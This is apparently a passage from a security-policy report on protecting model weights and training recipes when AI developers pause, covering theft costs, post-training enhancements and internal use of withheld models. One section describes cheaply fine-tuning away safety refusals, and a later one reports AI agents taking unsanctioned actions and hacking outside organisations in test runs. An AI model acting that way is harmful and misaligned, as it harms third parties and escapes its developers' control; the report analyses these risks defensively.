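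### What is known about the stored weights

OpenAI lists encryption, access controls and traffic limits for Astra's checkpoints, and it also has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. OpenAI's older post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that several people must approve access to storage that holds model weights, and that the access expires after a set time. These rules may have changed since then, as the post dates from when OpenAI was using GPT-4 to help assign access rights.

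The company's announcement of the pause on 18 August covers isolation, monitoring and alignment, but not the stored weights. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many copies it kept, where it kept them, or who held the keys. It is also unclear whether the encryption covers the copies a training system holds in memory, or whether the helpful-only versions get any extra protection. No outside audit of these measures seems to be public.

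As a simple precaution, OpenAI could have moved the held run's checkpoint to an isolated store until the run could go ahead. Maurya and colleagues regard a few gigabytes a second as slow for saving checkpoints, but even at 3 gigabytes a second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes only about 80 minutes to copy. A fully isolated store would add some hours, because staff would have to carry the drives. That delay would be worthwhile for a pause of two weeks or more, provided the company also deleted the copies left behind. It could delete them for its own protection even though nobody yet knows how to prove such a deletion to outsiders. OpenAI has not said whether it did any of this.

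## Training recipes as the target when no weights exist

A company that cancels a training run before it starts has no model weights to guard, but it still has the training recipe, which a thief could steal and use to try to build the model. The danger depends on what the recipe contains, how much computing power it saves, and what else the thief needs.

### What a recipe contains

The parts of a recipe differ greatly in size. Frontier developers don't publish the details, so the descriptions below are approximate.

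| Part | What it is | What it fits in | Could one person remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number, size and arrangement of the model's layers | A page or two | Yes |
| Settings | How large each training step is, how much data it uses, and how both change during the run | One small file | The important ones |
| Data mixture | The shares of code, web pages, books and other text, and the rules for filtering them | A short document and some code | The shares, but not the code |
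| Reinforcement learning environments | Practice tasks, the software they run in, and programs that mark the answers | A large collection of files | The ideas, but not the collection |
| Infrastructure code | Software that keeps thousands of chips working together | A large codebase | No |
| Records of failed experiments | Results, notes and messages about ideas that did not work | Many files on many systems | The main lessons |

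The training text is much larger than any of this. At roughly four bytes per token, the 20 trillion tokens in the report's earlier example would take about 80 terabytes, 40 times as much as the finished model's weights, so a thief would probably take the mixture and the filters and collect the text separately.

Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes Amodei's description of the ideas that make training cheaper. Some change the model's architecture, and others make the model run more efficiently on the hardware. An engineer could explain many of the architectural changes in a short conversation, but a hardware improvement may consist of thousands of lines of code that only work on one kind of chip.

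A very valuable idea can be short enough to state in a sentence. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, notes that deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years. A thief who learns one of these insights doesn't have to spend years finding it.

Records of failed experiments are valuable to a thief, who can use them to avoid repeating the failures. Suppose a developer tests 50 ideas, using 1,000 chip-days on each, and five of them work. A competitor would need 50,000 chip-days to repeat the search. A thief with the records could use 5,000 chip-days to check the five good ideas, or trust the records and skip the tests.

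### How stealing a recipe differs from stealing weights

A training recipe is much easier to steal than model weights because it is far smaller. A page of plain text takes about 3,000 bytes, so 2,000 pages of technical documents come to about 6 megabytes. At 100 megabits a second, sending them would take about half a second, while sending the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example would take almost two days. An alarm for huge transfers will not detect the documents being sent, and no network alarm will detect an employee who leaves remembering their contents.

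More people also need to know the recipe than need to be able to copy the weights. A company can let thousands of staff use a model while allowing very few to copy its weights, but researchers can't improve a training method without knowing how it works. If each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is about 2% with 20 people and about 18% with 200. The company can divide the recipe so that few people know all of it, but this makes it harder for researchers to learn from each other.

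The main disadvantage of stealing only the recipe is that the thief still has to train the model. A thief with the weights of the trillion-parameter model could run it on about 25 GPUs, but training it from the recipe would take 2.8 million chip-days, which is more than nine months with 10,000 chips. During that time, the run could fail or an intelligence agency could notice it.

A recipe also goes out of date faster than weights do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be just as useful in five years, but a secret training method gives a thief no advantage once everyone else has found it. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made some important innovations, and that its cheap models fitted the industry's existing cost trend. He expected several other companies to reach the same quality cheaply.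 A thief who had stolen the same methods from an American company a year earlier would have gained only a temporary lead over DeepSeek.

### Estimates of how fast methods improve

To put a value on a recipe, one needs to know how much computing power better methods save. Researchers usually measure this by asking how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates:

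- Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.4.
- For recognising images, the compute needed halved every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The interval is wider, at about 1.4 to 8.
- The price of running openly published models that reach a given score on a hard science test fell 3.2-fold a year after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. The 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.75.

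In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei put the fall in cost at fourfold a year, "give or take". These central estimates all lie between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The price of running a model can fall because its developer trained a smaller model for longer, which uses more training compute. The unadjusted fall in prices, 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, is therefore a poor guide to what a stolen recipe would save.

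*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and measures how much models improved each year for a fixed amount of training compute. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year, with a median of about 0.4. Because this range is sixteenfold, any precise value for a training recipe is hard to believe.

The saving also depends on the size of the run, so a thief with little compute would benefit less from many of the methods that large developers use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold at the scale of large 2023 models, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. For very small runs, of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold. But one chip from the earlier example could finish such a run in 20 seconds, and any serious thief would attempt a far larger one.

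According to the same paper, 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, the design used in today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Anyone could have learned most of this from the published papers, so these estimates overstate what a thief would have gained from secrets in those years. Leading developers now publish less about their methods, and the secret share of recent progress is probably larger, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

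### A worked example of a two-year lead

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year and a developer's secret methods are two years ahead of a thief's. Stealing the recipe would then cut the compute the thief needs by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If the trillion-parameter model takes 2.8 million chip-days with the developer's methods, an equally good model would take 25.2 million with the thief's own.

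The next table repeats the calculation for a range of rates. In each case, a thief with the recipe and 10,000 chips would finish in a little over nine months.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Saving from a two-year lead | Chip-days needed without the recipe | Time without it, using 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 2.4-fold | 6.6 million | 1.8 years |
| 2.7-fold | 7.3-fold | 20.4 million | 5.6 years |
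| 3-fold | 9-fold | 25.2 million | 6.9 years |
| 4-fold | 16-fold | 44.8 million | 12.3 years |
| 6.75-fold | 46-fold | 128 million | 35 years |

The last column exaggerates the time saved, because nobody would spend 35 years training one model. At a threefold rate, a competitor with 10,000 chips could work on its own methods for two years, reach the developer's current level, and then train the model in nine months, so stealing the recipe would save it about two years. A stolen recipe saves a capable competitor about as much time as the developer was ahead. It saves much more time for a group that has chips but could not have done the research.

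The recipe's value can also be measured in chips. With the old methods, the competitor would need 90,000 chips to finish in nine months. With the recipe, it would need only 10,000, so the theft saves it about 80,000 chips. This would be very attractive to a country that cannot buy enough of them.

The most likely thieves may be less than two years behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That gap reflects chips as well as methods, so the lead in methods alone could be shorter or longer. If it is also six to 12 months, a stolen recipe would save 1.7-fold to 3-fold at the threefold-a-year rate.

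The thief still has to own or rent the 10,000 chips, power them for nine months, collect terabytes of good text, and employ people who can keep the run going. If the thief's chips are a different kind from the developer's, the thief may also have to rewrite much of the infrastructure code. These requirements, like those for finishing a stolen checkpoint, mostly rule out criminal groups but not large AI companies or major states, whose staff could also fill in missing parts of the recipe.

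### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI trade secrets involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. A 2025 indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts it at more than 500. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

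The files described Google's AI chips, its systems built on GPUs, a networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In the terms of the table above, Ding took infrastructure code and designs for the hardware it runs on. Press accounts of the case mention no model weights, data mixtures or training settings.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of the Chinese company Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint reports that Zhisuan claimed in a document to have experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The same accounts do not describe any working system that Zhisuan built from the files. Zhisuan may have lacked the money and chips, or Google and the authorities may have stopped Ding first.

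Ding's legal position has changed several times:

1. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.
2. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges. He found that the evidence did not show beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood.
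3. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison, less one day, and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000.
4. Ding is appealing his conviction. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The usual sentencing range was zero to six months, but the judge went above it because he thought it did not reflect how serious the theft was. Even so, a possible year in prison is a weak deterrent for someone who could build a company on the stolen material, and it would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

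Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of secret files to a cloud account over a year. He also had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing, the judge called it "systematic" and "brazen". Under either description, a professional spy would presumably do better than Ding did.

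This is only one case, and it concerns a company's security in 2022 and 2023. The 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest the problem persists, although neither group of intruders was trying to build a competing model. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room has not been convicted. If the accusation is true, it shows how a thief could collect secrets without copying files.

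### How a recipe grows during a pause

A pause before training usually stops one large run while research on smaller models continues, as with Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run. The training recipe therefore keeps improving even though the company isn't using it to train a frontier model.

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a six-week pause cuts the compute needed for the cancelled model by about 12%. A one-year pause cuts it by two thirds, and a two-year pause by almost 90%. A thief with 10,000 chips who would have needed just over nine months to train the model at the start of the pause would need about three months after one year and about one month after two. A long pause could therefore mean that many more organisations are able to use the recipe the company is guarding.

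Much of this growth would have happened anyway, because research would also have continued if the company had gone ahead with the run. But a pause can speed it up by freeing chips for experiments. A run that uses 100,000 chips for six weeks takes 4.2 million chip-days, enough for 4,200 experiments of 1,000 chip-days each. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time and compute on later training as part of its normal cycle. No public information confirms or rules this out, but if it is right, the reinforcement learning part of Anthropic's recipe could improve quickly during the delay.

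A pause can also slow the improvement of the training recipe. Some problems appear only in very large training runs, and a company that isn't doing any will not learn how to solve them. The staff whom Anthropic has moved to safety and security projects will do less to make models more capable.

AI may soon affect the recipe more than staffing does. If models produce the "avalanche" of pretraining advances that Pachocki thinks possible from 2027, methods could improve much faster than threefold a year. At a tenfold rate, six weeks of research would cut compute needs by 23%. Amodei's proposed law would slow this down. According to Mathur, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for research on improving later ones. Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days, and it does not apply to security, alignment or safety work once the company has cleared the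 model for internal use.

A company could go further and stop all research meant to make models more capable. This would limit the jump in capability when training resumes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says governments may have to do something similar in a general halt, because better methods make every chip outside their supervision more dangerous. It lists bans on particular lines of research, surveillance of researchers' computers, and tracking of key people's locations and employers. A single company would find a freeze easier to arrange but hard to sustain, because researchers with nothing to do may leave for a competitor and take what they know with them.

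### Are secrets harder to protect than weights?

RAND considers algorithmic secrets far harder to contain than weights. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for protecting each as "Medium", meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice. These ratings are compatible with RAND's view, because the scale has only three grades and two problems with the same grade can differ in difficulty.

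Anthropic plans to move more research into restricted environments, like the clusters it uses for its most sensitive models. This could work well for the bulky parts of a recipe, such as reinforcement learning environments, infrastructure code and experiment logs. These are files, so a company can keep them on machines with no route to the internet, much as it would keep weights. In one respect they are easier to protect than the weights of a released model, because the company never has to put them on the servers that answer customers' requests.

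A restricted cluster protects the short parts of a recipe much less. A researcher who has seen the architecture can describe it from memory, and people discuss their results in meetings and messages. Unless Anthropic also moves those conversations into its restricted environments, intruders like those who read its messages in October could learn about a new method without entering those environments. Anthropic has not published a timetable for the move and has not said which research it will cover.

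Keeping secrets from more people also makes outside oversight harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access this implies, partly to hide intellectual property. An evaluator checking whether a paused company is still doing dangerous research would need to see that research, and would then know the secrets too.

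RAND's claim holds for ideas that a person can remember, which may be the most valuable parts of the recipe. It is weaker for large collections of code and training tasks. Losing part of a recipe also harms a company less than losing a set of weights, because a thief who learns the architecture but not the data mixture will train a worse model.

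## How a thief can make a stolen model more capable

A developer's tests measure what a model can do at the time, with the tools and computing power the testers gave it. A thief who has the weights can keep improving the model for years by training it further, building software around it, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The thief can also use methods invented after the tests. Researchers call these improvements post-training enhancements. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI progress increasingly comes from work done after a model's initial training.

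### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve the model by the same amount. If a model trained with C units of compute does as well with a new tool as a model trained with C′ units does without it, the gain is C′ / C.

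In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising one. The pair outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so this method improved the smaller model's results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

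Davidson and colleagues worked only from other people's published results. Most of the enhancements they studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The table gives five of them.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
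| Learning to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step when asked to | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, tries and revises its programs | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Developers have since built many of these methods into their models, so a thief who steals a 2026 model can't get the same gains from them again. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still relied on the 2023 review, which it summarised as finding a roughly fivefold gain for less than 1% of the original compute. More recent measurements give a better idea of how much capability a thief could still add.

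### Further training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on new examples or practice tasks. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 2.8 million chip-days to train. Fine-tuning it with 0.1% of that compute would take a thief with 200 chips two weeks. Using 1% would take almost five months.

One of the largest gains from further training came when developers taught models to reason at length. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a hard science test. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10.

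Roughly half of that gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking. If the two contributed equally, each accounted for a factor of about 3. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which models were built on the same base model.

Reasoning training can also take much more compute than the enhancements of 2023. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute of the models it studied. For the trillion-parameter model, 20% would be 560,000 chip-days, which would take a thief eight weeks with 10,000 chips and almost eight years with 200.

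A state that stole a base model could afford to train it further, and the model's test scores would not show how capable it could become. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with the best models people have made from them. Base models trained with more compute sometimes score lower than smaller ones, but the best scores after further training rise steadily with the compute used to train the base model. A low score is therefore little reassurance if the stolen base model is large.

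### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, divide up a job, keep notes and check its work. It leaves the weights unchanged, so adding one mainly requires engineering time and extra computation.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much scaffolds improve performance on software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. New models in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agents. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful or the test has become too easy.

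*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that models now learn in training to do much of what scaffolds used to do for them. Developers train models inside coding environments, where they learn to plan, recover from mistakes and decide when to stop. Early versions of DeepSeek's V4 models did hardly any better in a plain coding environment than in a chat window. The final versions had comparable base models but much more of this training, and they did clearly better in the coding environment. The paper calls this evidence only suggestive. If the paper is right, a thief can improve a finished model less by building a clever scaffold, but also loses less by not having the developer's scaffold.

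### More computation for each answer

A thief can also let the model work for longer, which requires no training and very little skill. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the longest hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt increased this length from about two hours to about 14. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the top of RAND's 2024 estimate, the higher limit raises the maximum cost of an attempt from $12.50 to $250.

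AISI had earlier found that this task length doubles every 4.7 months when the limit stays at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, the larger token budget improves models as much as about 13 months of progress would. A developer that tests only at the lower limit may think a dangerous capability is a year away when a thief willing to run the model for longer could already use it.

The benefit of a higher token limit varies greatly by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limits on five public tests well above their usual values. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics and on a test of expert knowledge. They rose by about one point or less on two software tests, whose usual limits were already high. Scores on medical questions barely changed, even though the limit was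 raised more than 600-fold.

Feedback explains some of the difference. On the expert knowledge test, repeated attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may wait weeks for a result and then be unable to interpret it. So extra computation probably improves a stolen model's hacking more than its work in biology.

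McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so a thief who puts more effort into a single subject might gain more than they measured.

### A model stopped at one fifth of the danger line

Suppose a company expects models to become dangerous at 100 units of effective compute and stops at 20. If a thief's enhancements multiply effective compute by five, the stolen model performs like one trained with 20 × 5 = 100 units, the level the company expects to be dangerous. The table shows the result for other stopping points and gains.

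| Effective compute of the stolen model | With a gain of 2 | With a gain of 5 | With a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 units | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 units | 100 | 250 | 500 |

The thief would need another 80 units of compute to reach the line by ordinary pretraining. If the enhancements take 1% of the original training compute, the thief needs only 0.2 units for them. A thief may therefore need little compute to cross a margin that looks large when measured in training compute.

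A thief gains only to the extent that their enhancements exceed those the company has already allowed for. Suppose the company set its limit at 100 units for models that already have enhancements worth a factor of three. A thief with enhancements worth a factor of five then gains only a factor of 5/3, or about 1.7, which raises a model from about 20 units to 33.

### When the arithmetic misleads

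Multiplying the gains from several enhancements usually gives too high a figure, because the enhancements overlap. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model made by training Qwen3.5 further, which raised its average score by 6.8 points. A method that uses about four times the computation per answer raised the original model's score by 6.1 points. Using both raised the score by only 8.8 points, compared with the 12.9 expected from adding the two gains. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

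A gain on one test also may not carry over to another. Learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with growing a virus. In the 2023 review, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but none on many other language tests.

The gain from an enhancement can change with the size of the model, as can the saving from a better training method. An enhancement that gives a fivefold gain on a small model might give a twofold or 20-fold gain on a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more, which would make figures from small models too low for larger ones.

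Some very large gains are artefacts of the method. When extra training compute barely improves a test score, any other improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For one mathematics test, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 million, and they found some of their figures implausibly high. Other enhancements can't be meaningfully measured this way. A model that can't run programs won't learn to do so through more pretraining, so no amount of compute is equivalent to giving it a tool that runs them.

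A factor of five is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, but a poor prediction for any particular danger. A company choosing a margin should also check what would happen with a factor of ten.

### How cheaply a thief can remove refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who has the weights can undo this training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises several relevant experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that Meta had published, with less than $200 of computing. Another group undid safety training with about 100 training examples. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

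Llama 2 is much smaller than a frontier model. If the cost of removing refusals grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be less than $3,000 for a trillion-parameter model. Even 100 times that would be small compared with the cost of training such a model.

Researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, though the developer can notice and stop such attempts.

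### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers are trying to build models that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. One older approach, called unlearning, trains a model to stop producing certain knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four such methods also stop a model from learning that knowledge later.

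Researchers applied the methods to a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors, then fine-tuned it on some of those facts. The treated model could still learn them. Its score on a measure of how much it could reproduce rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. In another experiment, the researchers blocked all learning in the 10% of each layer's internal channels that seemed most involved. The model still learned about three quarters of what it would have learned otherwise.

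Li and colleagues then developed a method that makes the relevant parts of a model less responsive to further training. They report that it resists retraining better than older methods across several model families. But the method mainly aims to keep a model from learning a skill it lacks, and a dangerous stolen model already has the skill. They suggest only that the method may help in that case too. They also don't count an attack as successful if it badly damages the model's ordinary abilities, though a thief who wants help with one weapon might accept that damage.

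Even if a company that has paused treats one copy of its model to resist retraining, earlier checkpoints and any "helpful-only" version would still be easy to retrain. The company would have to delete all of these, including versions it needs for safety research.

### What holds a thief back

The trillion-parameter model needs about 25 GPUs just to hold its weights, or roughly half that if the thief stores the weights at lower precision and accepts some loss of quality. This is enough to use the model, but not on a large scale.

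Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 25 of the chips in the earlier examples could at best process about 6,000 tokens a second and finish a 50-million-token attempt in a little over two hours. Real speeds are lower because the model writes its tokens one after another. At a tenth of the best speed, an attempt would take about 22 hours, and 1,000 attempts would take two and a half years. A state with 10,000 chips could run 400 copies at once and finish all 1,000 attempts in three days. Limited hardware would hold back a criminal group's hacking campaign more than its search for one good answer about a pathogen.

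A thief would find it harder to hire experts than to rent chips. One method in the 2023 review used only about 0.001% of the original training compute, but people first had to judge 800,000 steps of reasoning. At five seconds per step, that takes about 1,100 hours. To improve a model's ability in biology this way, a thief would need people who can tell good answers from bad ones, and a group that has such people needs the model less. Training a model on a better model's answers avoids much of this work, but a thief who has just stolen the best model has no better one to use.

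The thief may also lack the developer's training data, practice tasks and internal software. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people who have only a model's weights cannot rebuild it from scratch but can fine-tune it extensively. Lacking these materials would slow the thief most in large-scale reinforcement learning of the kind developers do. A thief who had also stolen the reinforcement learning part of the training recipe would have much less trouble.

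### The margin each pause needs

A company that pauses after training needs a margin between its test results and the point at which it strengthens security. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the model with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower bound on its capabilities, and adding a safety buffer. They think the buffer could be smaller if the company monitors how people use the model and blocks risky changes. But the company cannot monitor how a thief uses the model, so it needs the full buffer for theft.

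Safety policies give little detail on how large the buffer should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 25% on this point. The developer promised to account for uncertainty about later improvements but did not specify how large a buffer that required.

The longer a company keeps a model's weights, the more safety margin it needs. Suppose tests put a shelved model at 30 units, against a danger line of 100, and new enhancements double the capability a thief could get out of it each year. The model would reach 60 units after one year and cross the line before the end of the second. The company could retest it every few months with the newest methods, and strengthen its security or delete the weights in time. But this wouldn't help if a thief had copied the weights in the first month. The model therefore needs security from the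 start that matches how capable it could become while it is still useful to a thief.

A company that pauses before training also has to consider how much a thief could improve its best existing model. If the company cancels a training run that would have used 100 units of compute, and its last model used 20, a thief whose enhancements are equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute could make the old model roughly as capable as the cancelled one would have been. The old model may also be easier to steal, because the company can't isolate a model that customers are still using. The company should therefore protect the old model as if it were as dangerous as it feared the cancelled one would be. It is still better off than if it had trained the larger model, because the same enhancements would make a stolen 100-unit model equivalent to a 500-unit one.

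## Using a withheld model inside the company

A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public often keeps using it internally. Its staff may have the model write code, run experiments, look for security flaws or help design its successor. This use affects the risk of theft, because the weights must be in readable form on the machines that run the model.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a commentary hostile to the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites an Anthropic index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Neither figure separates released models from withheld ones, but a company that relies on AI this heavily has a strong reason to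 give its staff its best model.

### Weights in storage and weights in service

Suppose a company has withheld the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples. One running copy needs about 25 GPUs and generates perhaps 625 tokens a second. If 1,000 AI agents each use 50 tokens a second around the clock, the company needs 80 running copies on 2,000 GPUs. The table compares this with two more cautious arrangements. The numbers of people and stored copies are invented.

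| | Cold storage | Isolated cluster for safety work | Service for all staff and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | 2, encrypted and offline | The same 2, plus 1 running | The same 2, plus 80 running |
| GPUs holding readable weights | None | 25 | 2,000 |
| Users | None | 20 researchers | 3,000 staff and 1,000 agents |
| People who run the machines | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Outside suppliers | Maker of the drives | Makers of the chips and a few programs | Data centre operator, makers of the chips and many programs, outside testers |

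Running 80 copies of the model is less than 80 times as risky as running one, because the copies normally run the same software behind the same defences. An intruder who can reach one copy can probably reach the others, and needs only one. Much of the added risk comes from running the first copy, because the company has to decrypt the weights to use them. Further copies make it harder to be sure of deleting the model later.

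Running copies of the model inside the company also makes theft harder to spot. While the model is in cold storage, nobody has a reason to move the file, so any transfer is suspicious. But loading 80 copies of a 2-terabyte file moves 160 terabytes across the company's network, and one more copy might not attract attention until someone tried to send it outside.

Most of the 3,000 employees can use the model but cannot copy its weights. One of them could still collect the model's answers and train another model on them. At 50 tokens a second, an account would collect about 130 million tokens in 30 days, or roughly half a gigabyte of text. Sending that text out at 100 megabits a second would take about 40 seconds, compared with almost two days for the weights. The imitation would probably be worse than the original, and the company can limit how much each account uses. But keeping a model off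 the public API does not end this risk if thousands of employees can query it.

An intruder with an employee's password may be able to use the model too. If the model is good at hacking, the intruder could use it to attack the company's own servers, including those that hold the weights. The intruder could not use the model this way if it were in cold storage.

Outside suppliers add people and machines that the company does not control. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an August 2026 incident in which Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, the outside firm that also tested Astra for OpenAI. As far as the article shows, nobody stole Muse's weights, but a developer that uses outside testers evidently depends on their precautions as well as its own.

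### What the company gains

Researchers need to run a model to study whether it deceives people, how well monitors catch it, and whether a new kind of training has made it safer. An older model is often a poor substitute because the newer one may behave differently.

Internal use can also improve security. According to Mathur, Amodei said that the 18,000 security issues Anthropic had fixed were representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. AI therefore probably found many of them. Claude is also helping Anthropic write software to replace outside products.

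It is less clear that security work needs a withheld model. Suppose a released model finds 900 of the 1,000 flaws in a company's systems and the withheld one finds 60 more. The company should want to fix those 60, especially if a thief might soon have an equally good model. But it could find them without giving the model to 3,000 people, by copying its code to the isolated cluster and running the withheld model there for a few weeks.

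### What it risks

METR lists misuse by employees, for ideological or practical reasons, among the risks of undeployed models. It asks developers to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Such misuse may be hard to notice, because employees who work on hacking or biology have good reasons to ask the model alarming questions. The danger is greatest with "helpful-only" versions, which refuse fewer requests.

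The model may also do things that nobody asked for. Freedom Bunker reports that the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Tests like these may provoke more bad behaviour than ordinary work does.

But companies use their models so much that even rare failures matter. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs. If ordinary jobs went wrong at the same rate, a company whose agents did 10,000 jobs a day could expect a case about every five days. An agent that exceeds its permissions inside the company may also be close to source code and model weights.

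Internal use can also bring the next dangerous model sooner. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on a review that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. By these central estimates, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so work that would take 10 months without AI would take six with it.

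Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. METR also attributed most of the gain to AI that assists researchers rather than AI that works alone. The estimate covers Anthropic's use of AI in general, so withheld models may account for little of the gain.

Using a withheld model to speed up research can produce a more dangerous model before the company is ready to secure it. Suppose a company expects a much more dangerous model in 20 months and is building a facility, due in 18 months, that should protect the model against state hackers. If internal use cuts the research to 12 months, the model will arrive six months before the facility instead of two months after it. AI can help find and fix software flaws faster, but it probably can't speed up construction and hardware deliveries by as much.

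### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

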